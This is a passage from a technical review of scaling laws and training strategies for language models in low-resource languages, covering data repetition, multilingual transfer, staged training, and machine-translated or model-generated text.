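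All of these experiments used English text. Akimoto and colleagues tested the older formula on Japanese, Indonesian and Swahili, with models trained on one language at a time. On average, it explained about 75% of the variation in held-out losses, but only 47% when predicting the effect of a new number of epochs. They raised the average to 85% by letting extra parameters lose value faster as the epochs increase, which fits Lovelace and colleagues' finding that large models tolerate less repetition. Of the three languages, only Swahili is lower-resource, and they note that languages with far less text usually can't support a scaling study. Their full law, like the ATLAS law, also covers training that mixes in text from other languages.

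### Vocabulary in a very small model

A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its tokenizer's fixed vocabulary, and these numbers count as parameters. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and only 128 numbers per token, the embeddings take up 6.4 million parameters, more than the entire 5-million-parameter model that matches 100 million tokens of text. With 4,096 numbers per token, as in many models of about 7 billion parameters, they take up 205 million, or about 3% of the total. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) compares Hoffmann and colleagues' law, which counts all parameters, with an earlier one by Kaplan and colleagues that leaves the embeddings out. Whether embeddings are counted can completely change the estimate of how large a model the text supports when that model is very small, though it matters little for a large one.

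A smaller vocabulary saves parameters but splits words into more pieces. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off for Mongolian, Tibetan and Uyghur in *Scaling Laws or Threshold Effects* by adding a shared vocabulary of 140 to 195,000 tokens to existing models. In models with byte-level tokenizers, small additions made performance worse, and it improved only once the added vocabulary passed 9,000 tokens. The best balance was at 79,500 tokens, which cut training time by more than 71%. But these models had 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters and had already learned other languages, and a vocabulary of 79,500 tokens would not fit in a model of 5 million parameters.

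The token count used in the scaling law also depends on the tokenizer. At 20 tokens per parameter, FineWeb2's Telugu text would support a model of about 95 million parameters with BLOOM's tokenizer and 450 million with Llama 3's, even though the information in the text is the same. A ratio estimated on English with one tokenizer is therefore a weak guide for another language with a different tokenizer.

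### Goldfish: small models for 350 languages

Scaling laws predict loss, but they don't show what a model trained on so little text can do. Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2024) provide the broadest evidence in *Goldfish*, for which they trained 1,154 single-language models covering 350 languages. Before then, 215 of those languages had no dedicated public text-generating model.

Separate models for each language were trained on 5 MB, 10 MB, 100 MB and 1 GB of text, where the language had that much after adjusting for its byte premium. These sizes equal about 1 million, 2 million, 20 million and 200 million tokens of English. All 350 languages had 5 MB, but only 166 had 100 MB and 83 had 1 GB. The models had 39 million parameters for the two smallest sizes and 125 million for the others, and each was trained for ten epochs. Further epochs often raised the loss of the 5 MB models, long before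 the roughly 16 epochs at which the repetition formula predicts sharply lower returns.

Given the prompt "Goldfish are", an English model trained on 5 MB of text repeated "of the most" several times. Grammatical sentences began to appear at 100 MB. The 1 GB model wrote that goldfish are a species "found in the sea", which is grammatical but wrong, since goldfish live in fresh water.

Chang and colleagues compared the small models with four multilingual models of 4.5 billion to 10 billion parameters, using translated sentences from a test set called FLORES. The small models predicted the text better than all four in 98 of 204 languages. Chang and colleagues also trained bigram models, which count pairs of tokens to predict each token from only the one before it. Even these beat BLOOM, which has 7.1 billion parameters, in 20 of its 46 languages. But the small models beat XGLM 7.5B, which covers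 mainly languages with plenty of text, in only 2 of 30 languages. Their advantage was largest where the multilingual models had seen very little of the language. For example, BLOOM's training data included only 0.07 MB of Akan, a language with about 8 million speakers.

The small models also did well on grammar and badly on reasoning.

| Test | Guessing | Goldfish, 125M | Gemma 3, 1B | Llama 3.2, 1B |
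|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (MultiBLiMP) | 50.0 | 78.8 | 78.0 | 77.4 |
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 25.0 | 28.2 | 22.7 | 28.9 |
| Common-sense reasoning (XCOPA) | 50.0 | 55.1 | 59.7 | 55.9 |
| Story endings (XStoryCloze) | 50.0 | 52.3 | 58.5 | 55.1 |

The results show that good grammar is a poor sign of understanding. Because the multilingual models in the table also scored close to guessing on the last three tests, there is no evidence here that a single-language model is especially bad at reasoning. Chang and colleagues suggest that reasoning patterns may carry over between languages more easily than grammar does, in which case text in other languages would help most with reasoning. The comparison models date from 2022 to 2025 and are much smaller than today's leading systems, so the results are weak evidence of how those systems perform in the same languages.

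### Getting more from fixed text

Most research on scaling has assumed that text is plentiful and computation is scarce. The opposite is true for a small language. Several groups have studied this case since 2025 because developers of the largest models expect to face it in English too. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by 3% while the computation spent on pretraining quadruples.

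They limited themselves to 200 million tokens of English web text and looked for the lowest loss that any amount of computation could reach. With the usual training settings, adding parameters or epochs eventually caused overfitting, and the best loss was 3.75. They then increased weight decay, a setting that keeps pulling the parameters towards zero during training and so makes it harder for a model to memorise. The usual value is 0.1, and the best value for their largest models was about 30 times higher. With this change, the loss kept falling up to 1.4 billion parameters, 140 times the matched size. It followed the curve

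$$L(N) = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

with $N$ in billions. At 1.4 billion parameters the first term is already down to about 0.04, so an even larger model could gain very little.

Ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions, did better than training one very large model. Kim and colleagues' best ensemble, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much text. By extending fitted curves well beyond their experiments, they estimate that an unlimited number of models of unlimited size would reach a loss of 3.17. A developer using the usual settings would need 5.17 times as much text, or about 1 billion tokens, to match that loss.

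Running five or eight models for every answer takes a lot of computation, but a developer can avoid most of it through distillation, in which a small model learns from text that a larger one has written. Kim and colleagues distilled eight models of 300 million parameters into one of the same size as each. The distilled model had a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model of that size that they had trained directly. Goldfish's 1 GB models used about as much text as these experiments, but they were smaller and were not ensembled, so many of the 83 languages could probably have noticeably better models without any new text.

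Lovelace and colleagues confirm the benefit of weight decay. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%, but increased the loss for models that read their text only once. With 250 million unique tokens, the higher setting performed better once the training budget passed about $3 \times 10^{18}$ operations. At $10^{19}$ operations, it reached a perplexity of 20.3, compared with 23.1 for the usual setting.

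Another approach is to change the training task. A standard language model predicts tokens from left to right, so its task is the same in every epoch. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random, and each epoch hides different ones. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, reports that standard models did better near the compute-optimal point but soon began to overfit on repeated text, while diffusion models kept improving and eventually overtook them. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of this advantage to the random hiding of tokens. In its experiments, standard models matched or beat diffusion models when trained with similar random disruption and weight decay. A developer working on a small language may therefore get much of the benefit without switching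 to diffusion models.

Kim and colleagues also tried their methods on a pretrained model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. They continued training it on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, repeating the text and averaging eight copies of the model. The ensemble scored 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens with the usual settings. Heavier weight decay did not help here, although it had been essential for the models trained from scratch.

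## How far can text in other languages make up the shortage?

A developer who has run out of text in one language can add text in others. For example, a model trained on English text may learn patterns that English shares with Swahili, and then need less Swahili text to learn the rest. But a model of fixed size has to spread its parameters over more languages, which can raise the loss in each of them. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality.

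### Early measurements

The term comes from Conneau and colleagues (2019). They found that as a model of fixed size was trained on more languages, its performance at first improved, especially in low-resource languages, and later got worse, as summarised in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025).

Before they built the Goldfish models, Chang and colleagues studied the effect in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023), using single-language and multilingual models across 250 languages. Their largest models had only 45 million parameters, and a model that small has little room for a second language. He and colleagues (2024) then fitted a scaling law to results from 23 languages, using models that Foroutan and colleagues put at 85 million parameters. As Akimoto and colleagues write it, the law multiplies the Chinchilla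 loss by a penalty:

$$L = \left(E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right) r^{-\gamma}$$

Here $D$ is the number of training tokens across all languages, and $r is the share of them in the target language (in the original version, the share from its whole language family). If $\gamma$ is 0.1, halving the share raises the loss by about 7%. The law assumes that all text from outside the family is equally useful, so a developer can't use it to choose between adding Spanish and adding Chinese.

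### Effective data

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, give each source of text its own weight. They ran 774 training experiments on MADLAD-400, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters and more than 400 training languages, and measured the loss in 48 of those languages. They call it the largest multilingual scaling study so far. Their law keeps the form of the Chinchilla law but replaces the number of tokens with "effective data":

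$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}} \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = S(D_t) + \sum_i \tau_i\, S(D_i) + \tau_{\text{other}}\, S(D_{\text{other}})$$

The first part of $D_{\text{eff}}$ is text in the target language. The second is text in a few chosen transfer languages, in practice the three that appear most often alongside the target in training. The third is text in all remaining languages. Each weight $\tau$ is the number of target-language tokens that one token of the other text is worth. The function $S$ discounts repeated text using the same curve as Muennighoff and colleagues.

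Swahili, for example, has 770 million tokens in MADLAD-400. By the previous section's repetition formula, ten passes through them are worth about 6 billion new tokens. If an English token were worth a tenth of a Swahili one, a figure chosen only for illustration, 60 billion English tokens would add the equivalent of another 6 billion Swahili tokens and double the effective supply.

Longpre and colleagues tested their scaling law on language mixtures they had not used to fit it. The law explained 82% of the variation in loss, compared with 66% when they merged the transfer languages with the rest and 61% for the Chinchilla law. So the choice of languages matters as well as the amount of text.

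They also fitted a separate scaling law for each of English, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili. The curves showing the best use of a growing compute budget are nearly parallel, but those for Hindi and Swahili bend upwards at the largest budgets. The collection has only 7.9 billion tokens of Hindi and far fewer of Swahili, so at those budgets the models are repeating text heavily.

The formulas behind the curves differ more than the curves appear to. The exponent $\beta$ is 0.64 for French and 0.26 for Swahili, so doubling the text would cut the part of the loss due to limited text by 36% in French but only 16% in Swahili. The Swahili formula also has $E = 0$, which would mean a large enough model with enough text could predict Swahili perfectly. No model could do that, so the formula is probably unreliable far outside the range of the experiments.

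### Which languages help which

To choose languages to add, a developer needs to know how much each one helps the target. Longpre and colleagues estimated this for every pairing of 38 languages, or 1,444 pairs. The basic experiment uses two models of 2 billion parameters. One trains on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone. The other trains on an even mix of the target and a source language until it reaches the same loss. If it needs $D_{\text{bi}}$ tokens to get there, the transfer score is

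$$\text{score} = 2 - \frac{D_{\text{bi}}}{42\text{ billion}}$$

A score of 0 means the mixed model needed 84 billion tokens, 42 billion of them in the target language, so the source text neither helped nor hurt. A score of 1 means source text was as useful as target text. A negative score means the mixed model needed more target text than the model that never saw the source language.

English is among the five best source languages for 19 of the 30 targets in the main chart, followed by French with 16, Spanish with 13 and Hebrew with 11. In a shorter account for Google, also called *ATLAS*, Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026) report that Norwegian gains most from Swedish and German, Malay from Indonesian, and Arabic from Hebrew. Sharing a writing system or a language family improves the score. A shared writing system has the larger effect, probably because languages in the same script can share tokens.

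The average score is −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. By the formula, the mixed model needed about 12% and 20% more target text, respectively, than the single-language one, so adding a second language hurt on average. This is less discouraging for a scarce language because scores improve with larger models and shorter training. A run of 42 billion tokens is very long for a language with 1 billion, which would have to repeat its text 42 times.

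Across all language pairs, how much one language helps another hardly predicts how much the second helps the first (the correlation is −0.11). French and Spanish help each other about equally, as do Russian and Ukrainian, but the help between Chinese and Persian is very uneven.

Urdu and Pashto have clearly negative scores with every other language in the study. If that is right, mixing in other languages would be a poor way to make up their shortage of text. But these scores are estimates, because Longpre and colleagues ran the two-model experiment only for pairs among ten languages with a fair amount of text, including English and Hindi. They give the number of measured pairs as 80 in one place and 90 in another. For the other pairs, they trained a multilingual model further on one language at a time, recorded how its loss changed in the others, and used a statistical model to predict the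 scores. The predictions explained 85% of the variation among the measured pairs, but none of those pairs included a language with as little text as Urdu or Pashto.

### Adding more languages

The transfer scores describe two languages at a time, while a commercial model may cover a hundred. For this case Longpre and colleagues trained models on 4 to 50 languages, with equal amounts of text in each, and fitted

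$$L = L_\infty + A\,\frac{K^{0.11}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{-0.04}}{D_t^{\beta}}$$

where $K$ is the number of languages and $D_t$ is the amount of text in each. The exponent 0.11 is the curse. With four times as many languages, the part of the loss due to limited model size grows by a factor of $4^{0.11}$, or about 16%. The exponent −0.04 is transfer between languages, and it shrinks the part due to limited text by about 5%.

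A developer who wants to cover four times as many languages without raising the loss in any of them must bring both parts back to their old values:

$$\frac{N'}{N} = 4^{0.11/\alpha} \approx 1.4 \qquad \frac{D_t'}{D_t} = 4^{-0.04/\beta} \approx 0.685 \qquad \frac{D_{\text{total}}'}{D_{\text{total}}} = 4 \times 0.685 = 2.74$$

According to Longpre and Ebrahimi, doubling the number of languages a model covers requires 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text.

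| Languages | Parameters | Total text | Text per language | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many | × 1.18 | × 1.66 | 17% less | × 1.96 |
| Four times as many | × 1.4 | × 2.74 | 32% less | × 3.8 |

Training four separate models, each covering a quarter of the languages, would take four times the original computation, so training one combined model saves very little computation. It does reduce the text needed per language by 32%, but that is a small saving for a language with a hundredth of the text it needs. If the formula held at any scale, making up even a tenfold shortage this way would take more than 4,000 times as many languages.

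The law assumes equal amounts of text in every language and ignores repetition, so it doesn't cover the more common approach of adding a lot of English to a small amount of text in another language. Foroutan and colleagues tested this approach on 30 languages, using models with 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters. When they held the total at 100 billion tokens, the loss in the other languages stayed about level until English made up 40% of the text, and then rose. When they kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added English on top, the loss in those languages hardly changed, even with English at 60%. Adding English therefore takes more computation but does little harm, as long as it doesn't replace text in the other languages.

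They also tested for the curse directly, by training models of 3 billion parameters on 25 to 400 languages. Each run used 100 billion tokens. English made up 40% of them, and the rest were divided among the other languages in one of two ways. The natural distribution gives each language a share proportional to the amount of text it has. Temperature sampling makes the shares more even. At the setting they used, a language with a thousandth as much text as another gets about an eighth as much training.

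| Languages | English loss, natural | English loss, evened out | English test score, natural | English test score, evened out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 | 50.1% | 43.2% |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 | 49.3% | 43.8% |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 | 49.6% | 42.1% |

Loss in the other languages also stayed stable under the natural distribution and rose by up to about 0.1 with temperature sampling. Foroutan and colleagues conclude that the main problems are the model's limited capacity and poor-quality text in the smallest languages, rather than the number of languages. Temperature sampling repeats that poor-quality text more often.

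The natural distribution is a weak test of the curse, however. The text came from FineWeb2, where only about 200 languages have as many as 10,000 documents, so going from 200 languages to 400 adds almost nothing to the mixture and can hardly hurt the model. The runs with temperature sampling are more informative, and they show a penalty that is small for a sixteenfold increase in languages. That fits the mild curse in the ATLAS law, under which a model would need about twice the parameters for that increase if the law held for 400 languages.

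Text in languages other than English can also help. Foroutan and colleagues trained models on a group of Slavic languages with English, Russian or both as the dominant language. English and Russian worked about equally well when either made up no more than half of the text. Above that share, with very little text left for the smaller languages, Russian was slightly better. Using both gave the lowest loss. The results were the same for languages written in Cyrillic script, including unrelated ones such as Kazakh.

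### Starting from a multilingual model

A developer can continue training an existing multilingual model on the target language instead of training a new one. Longpre and colleagues call this fine-tuning, although it uses plain text in the same way as pretraining. Their starting model had been trained on 1 trillion tokens in 420 languages. English made up 5% of the tokens, and most other large languages made up 1.4% each.

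The fine-tuned model performs much better at first, but a model trained from scratch eventually catches up. With 2 billion parameters, the model trained from scratch overtook the fine-tuned one after 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Longpre and colleagues offer no firm explanation for the differences between languages.

Low-resource languages don't have enough text to reach even the lower figure of 144 billion tokens. A model would have to make 187 passes over Swahili's 770 million tokens to train on that many, and by the repetition formula, no number of passes could make them worth more than about 13 billion new tokens. Even with endless repetition, a language would need nearly 9 billion tokens of its own to match 144 billion new ones. For any language with much less than that, these results favour starting from a multilingual model.

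Smaller models reach the crossover sooner. Longpre and colleagues fitted a formula for the computation at which training from scratch catches up, but they print two versions of it. The constant is 10,283,128 in the caption of their chart and 1,113,708 in the text beside it:

$$C = 10{,}283{,}128 \times N^{1.65} \qquad \text{or} \qquad C = 1{,}113{,}708 \times N^{1.65}$$

The text has $\log(C)$ on the left, which must be a slip, since it would make the computation impossibly large. The paper's results make the second constant more plausible. For 2 billion parameters, dividing $C$ by $6N$ gives 1.9 trillion tokens with the first constant and 206 billion with the second, and only 206 billion is within the measured range. With the second constant, even a model of 100 million parameters would need about 29 billion tokens before training from scratch became the better choice, still more than repeated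 Swahili text could be worth.

The formula does not account for repetition. Longpre and Ebrahimi also caution that the exact thresholds depend on the starting model and its mix of languages. The crossover would probably come later for a starting model trained on more text in the target language or related languages.

### Repeating scarce text within a mixture

A developer who does train from scratch has to decide how much of the mixture the scarce language should take up. If its share is too small, the model sees little of the language. If it is too large, so much repetition makes the model overfit. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied this choice in more than 2,000 training runs at Apple, with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. In most of their language experiments they restricted German to between 50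 million and 1 billion tokens and mixed it with unlimited English. The number of passes through the German text is

$$\text{passes} = \frac{h \times D_{\text{total}}}{D_{\text{target}}}$$

where $h$ is the share of German in the mixture.

The loss fell as the number of passes grew, then rose as the model began to overfit. With longer training, the best number of passes rose to as many as 15 to 20. The new English text keeps the model from simply memorising the German. French and Swahili gave similar results.

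The best share of German in the training data could be small. With 50 million German tokens available, it was 9.5% for the model with 101 million parameters and 1.9% for the one with 539 million. Both models trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, which came to 54 billion tokens for the larger one. About 1 billion of those were German, equal to 20 passes through the available German text. The smaller model made about 19 passes. Larger models began to overfit earlier but reached a lower loss before that point.

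Sedova and colleagues contrast their 15 to 20 passes with the common rule that text in a single-language run should repeat no more than four times. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because four is roughly the limit up to which repeated text is almost as good as new text, while 15 to 20 passes give the lowest loss. Still, Lovelace and colleagues got their best single-language models with only three to five passes, so mixing languages probably does allow more repetition, though how much more depends on the training budget.

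Another of their experiments is relevant to how strictly scarce text should be filtered. From a collection of English web pages, they took either the 1% that a quality classifier rated highest (26 million tokens) or broader selections. After 30 billion tokens of training, the lowest loss was 2.80 with the top 1% and 2.33 with pages from the 90th to the 99th percentile. Repeating the narrow selection so often did more harm than including slightly worse pages. For a small language, keeping only the best pages may therefore produce a worse model than a looser filter would, provided that the extra pages really are in the language.

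### One stage or two

Sedova and colleagues kept the mixture the same throughout each run. A developer could instead train mostly on English first and leave the scarce language for the end. Akimoto and colleagues compared both approaches with training on the target language alone, using English paired with Japanese, Indonesian or Swahili. Their M³ law is a single formula that covers repeated data (multi-epoch), mixed languages (multi-lingual) and training in stages (multi-stage).

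For any given computing budget, training on the target language alone was best when there was plenty of text in it, but two-stage training was best once the text fell below a threshold that depended on the budget. Mixing both languages in a single stage was never the best choice for any of the three language pairs.

The law explains this with two versions of He and colleagues' penalty:

$$\text{one stage: } r^{-0.1021} \qquad\qquad \text{two stages: } r_f^{-0.1021}\left(\frac{r}{r_f}\right)^{-0.0434}$$

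Here $r$ is the target language's share of the whole run and $r_f$ its share of the final stage. If the final stage is entirely in the target language, $r_f$ is 1 and the two-stage penalty becomes $r^{-0.0434}$. With a target share of one sixteenth, the penalties are

$$16^{0.1021} \approx 1.33 \qquad\qquad 16^{0.0434} \approx 1.13$$

so the loss is about 33% above the baseline in one stage and 13% above it in two.

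| Target language's share of the run | Extra loss, one stage | Extra loss, two stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 7% | 3% |
| 1/4 | 15% | 6% |
| 1/8 | 24% | 9% |
| 1/16 | 33% | 13% |

The baseline is a model trained on the same total number of tokens, all of them new text in the target language. A low-resource language doesn't have that much text, so the table compares each mixture with an ideal that developers can't reach. By this estimate, two-stage training with a sixteenth of the target-language text comes within 13% of the baseline loss. That gap is still noticeable. If the baseline loss were 3.0 (a perplexity of 20), two-stage training would give a perplexity of about 30 and one-stage training about 54.

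The exponents come from Japanese and English text with no repetition. The smallest share tested was one eighth, so the last row is an extrapolation. Text in a related language might help more.

The amount of target-language text used before the final stage of training hardly matters. Akimoto and colleagues varied its share of the first stage from zero to half, and loss was only slightly higher at the low end. In 307 further runs with three stages, how they divided the target text between the first two made almost no difference. A first stage with no target text is ordinary English pretraining, so a developer could skip it by downloading a finished English model. This agrees with Longpre and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning works better when text is scarce.

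Foroutan and colleagues tried several training orders, such as a quarter of the training in English followed by all languages together. The loss in most other languages ended up the same as when they mixed everything from the start. This is compatible with the M³ law, in which the gain comes from concentrating one language at the end and what happens earlier has little effect. The final stage in Foroutan and colleagues' experiments always contained the full mixture, so no single language took up much of it. But a model meant to serve many languages can't concentrate on each of them at the end of training.

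Ending training on one language may also weaken the model in the others. Each time Foroutan and colleagues introduced new languages, the loss on the earlier ones rose for a while. The M³ law covers only the target language, so it doesn't show how much a model's English declines in the final stage, which a developer who wants a translation system would need to know.

Mixing also changes how often the scarce text should repeat. The single-language rule from the previous section, $D^*(C)$ divided by the available text $D_T$, gives too many epochs for a mixture, where the target language supplies only a share $r$ of the tokens. Akimoto and colleagues derive

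$$k^* \approx \frac{r\,D^*(C)}{D_T}$$

for a fixed share and few repetitions. At the same budget, the language with 160 million tokens that needed about 40 epochs on its own would need only five as an eighth of a mixture.

The best model size, by contrast, stays close to what it would be with plenty of target-language text. Text in the other language fills the rest of the training run, so a developer with little target-language text does not have to choose a small model.

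### How well the laws predict

Akimoto and colleagues compared the laws on their own experiments by fitting each law to part of the results and using it to predict the rest, such as runs with larger models or more epochs. They scored the predictions with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions only as good as always guessing the average loss, and negative for worse ones.

| Law | All runs | One-stage runs only |
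|---|---|---|
| M³ | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Sedova and colleagues | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| ATLAS | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Chinchilla | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| He and colleagues | −0.03 | −0.10 |

The first column gives the M³ law an advantage, because none of the other laws was designed for two-stage training, but the M³ law also does best on one-stage runs. ATLAS appears here in a reduced form, because its separate language weights have no effect when English is the only other language. It did much better in tests by Longpre and colleagues, which used different data. Even the best law here leaves about a third of the variation unexplained, so a developer could use it to choose between training plans but should not rely on the exact loss it predicts.

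The experiments were also small, with budgets of at most $10^{18}$ operations and a single run for each setting. They always used English as the helper language, paired with target languages from other families. Every target language had more text than most languages in FineWeb2. Swahili, which had the least text of the targets, had enough for only part of the experiments, and too little to show how the best number of epochs changes with the supply of text.

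A lower loss doesn't guarantee a more capable model either. Akimoto and colleagues gave their Japanese models four tests of question answering and reading. Models with a lower loss tended to score higher, with a correlation of −0.70 between loss and average score, but on one of the question-answering tests the correlation was only −0.12. On several other kinds of test, such as common-sense reasoning, almost every model scored zero. Loss also doesn't measure whether refusals taught in English carry over to another language, which depends on safety training.

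A model's loss in a language reflects both general abilities such as reasoning, which Akimoto and colleagues expect to transfer well between languages, and knowledge specific to that language, which transfers less. A model could lower its loss in Hausa by learning from English text and still not know which local products are toxic, because few English pages mention them.

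## Can translated, generated or newly collected text end the shortage?

Adding English text to the training mixture improves a model's Swahili only to the extent that the two languages have something in common. Developers can also try to increase the supply of Swahili text by translating from a language with more text, generating new text with a language model, digitising books and speech, or asking people to contribute.

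### Machine translation

Translation produces a great deal of text cheaply. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) describe an open collection of 4.8 trillion translated tokens in 36 languages. They took 155 million English web pages that a quality classifier had rated highly, about 100 billion tokens in total, and translated them into each language. Small translation systems translated the pages one sentence at a time, and software reassembled them. For the larger languages, the researchers also used Tower+, a language model specialised in translation. The collection has 153 times as much Irish text as HPLT 3.0 and 182 times as much Maltese.

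Producing the 2.2 trillion tokens of Tower+ translations took about 3.1 million hours on Nvidia A100 chips, or 1.4 hours per million tokens. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, a billion tokens would cost about $2,800. The small systems have at most 230 million parameters and need far less computation.

To test the translations, Idahl and colleagues trained models with about 2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of either translated text or native text from HPLT 2.0. On average across Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on translations matched the final score of those trained on native text after 28 billion tokens, and ended about 15% ahead. But the English source pages had passed a stricter quality filter than the native pages, and Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that this alone could explain the gain. Also, none of the five languages is short of text.

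Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, tested something closer to what a developer with little native text would do. They translated English text into Indonesian and Tamil and trained models of 124 million to 774 million parameters on native text alone, translations alone, or translations followed by a smaller amount of native text.

| Test, 774M models | Native only | Translated only | Translated, then native |
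|---|---|---|---|
| Native tokens, Indonesian / Tamil | 4.3B / 5.0B | none | 1.0B / 2.5B |
| Grammar, Indonesian | 57.4 | 49.7 | 54.5 |
| Grammar, Tamil | 70.9 | 62.8 | 72.8 |
| Sentiment, Indonesian | 63.7 | 62.6 | 63.7 |
| Sentiment, Tamil | 86.2 | 90.6 | 92.1 |
| Logical inference, Indonesian | 56.6 | 61.6 | 61.4 |
| Logical inference, Tamil | 43.4 | 43.6 | 45.6 |

Guessing scores 50 on the grammar test, so the Indonesian model trained only on translations had learned almost none of the grammar it covers. Adding a final stage of training on native text recovered much of the lost performance. Models trained on translations and then native text also had a lower loss on native text than models trained only on the same amount of native text. In Tamil, they did better with 2.5 billion native tokens than the native-only models did with 5 billion.

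The Tamil result is surprising because the translations were poor. The translation system scored 4.6 for Tamil and 38.7 for Indonesian on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. BLEU tends to give lower scores to languages with long, complex words, but the gap is still large. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) describes an earlier translated collection that includes Swahili and Welsh, and suggests that the main patterns of the source text survive imperfect translation.

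Velasco and Roque had a language model simplify the English before translation by shortening sentences and replacing rare words, which should make it easier to translate. At every model size, models trained on the simplified translations had a higher loss on native text than models trained on unsimplified ones, probably because the simplified English had about a quarter fewer distinct words.

### How much is a translated token worth?

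*Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (Kunz, 2026) provides numbers for estimating the value of translated text. Kunz trained 125-million-parameter models, using the same set-up as Goldfish, on native English and on English translated from 24 languages. The translations came from FineTranslations, which contains FineWeb2's text in more than 500 languages, translated into English (InfoQ, *Hugging Face Releases FineTranslations, a Trillion-Token Multilingual Parallel Text Dataset*, 2026). Because the translations were in English, she could use good English tests.

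On native English web pages, the native model had a perplexity of 29.1 with 100 MB of training text and 15.3 with 1 GB. Models trained on a full 1 GB of translations fell in between, from 21.0 for text translated from Swedish to 26.0 for Ukrainian. If loss falls in a straight line against the logarithm of the amount of text, a translated gigabyte with perplexity $P$ is worth

$$100\text{ MB} \times 10^{x} \qquad x = \frac{\ln 29.06 - \ln P}{\ln 29.06 - \ln 15.25}$$

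of native text. That gives about 320 MB for Swedish and 150 MB for Ukrainian, so a translated token was worth 15% to 32% of a native one. The native training text came from the same collection as the test pages, which favours it. On news articles, the best translated text was worth about 53% by the same calculation.

These fractions are probably too high for a low-resource language, because translating into English is easier than translating out of it. The quality of the translation system was the best predictor of perplexity in Kunz's experiments.

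Take a language with 200 million native tokens, about as much as Goldfish's 1 GB models used. If its developer adds $T$ translated tokens, each worth a fraction $f$ of a native one, the effective supply and the matching model size at 20 tokens per parameter are

$$D = 200\text{ million} + f\,T \qquad N = \frac{D}{20}$$

| Value of a translated token | Model size, 1 billion added | Model size, 10 billion added |
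|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | 10 million |
| 0.1 | 15 million | 60 million |
| 0.3 | 25 million | 160 million |
| 0.5 | 35 million | 260 million |
| 1 | 60 million | 510 million |

Ten billion translated tokens, each worth a tenth as much as a native token, support the same model as one billion native tokens. Since translation is cheap, a developer can in theory make up for low quality with quantity. But $f$ is likely to fall as $T$ grows, because additional translated text omits the same things. Kunz's models were trained on at most 1 GB of text, so the right-hand column extrapolates about fiftyfold beyond that.

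As earlier sections showed, the best model for a small body of text can be far larger than the 20-to-1 rule suggests, so the ratios between rows are more reliable than the model sizes. Repeating native text is also a cheap alternative to a small amount of translation. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, training on the 200 million native tokens four times instead of once adds the equivalent of 540 million new ones. A billion translated tokens, each worth half a native token, would add the equivalent of 500 million.

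### Text written or rephrased by a model

A language model can also write training text directly. Usually the developer gives it a web page and asks for a textbook chapter, a blog post or a story on the same subject.

In *BhashaKritika*, Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025) generated about 540 billion tokens this way in ten Indian languages for the Indian company Krutrim. By their count, FineWeb2 has only about 40 billion words in Indian languages. About 70% of the new text started from English web pages. To vary the content, they also gave the models invented personas, such as a young software engineer from Bangalore who goes to the gym at night.

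Rephrasing existing pages raises quality without adding volume. In *From Data to Device* (2026), a model rewrote 84 billion tokens of mediocre German web text into 73 billion. Models trained only on the rewritten text did as well as models trained on web text that was originally better.

The model that generates the text doesn't have to be large. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that text rephrased by a model with 8 billion parameters was more useful than text from one with 3 billion, but a model with 70 billion brought no further gain. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) finds that models above 10 billion parameters are not always necessary and that the wording of the instructions matters most. But a model can only write well in a language it has already learned, and models learn low-resource languages least well.

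Manoj and colleagues had people compare three models before choosing which to use for each language. None was good enough to write Kannada directly, so they generated English text and translated it. Only one was good enough for Odia. When the models worked from English pages, automatic filters rejected 0.6% of the Bengali output and 17% of the Gujarati. A news story about the government of Telangana, where people speak Telugu, could lead a model to write in Telugu when the instructions asked for Gujarati.

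The same problem affects the labelled examples that developers use to train a model for one task. *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compared generated examples with human ones. Even with the best generation method, scores were lower than with human examples, by 3.1% in German, 5.8% in English and 11.5% in Welsh.

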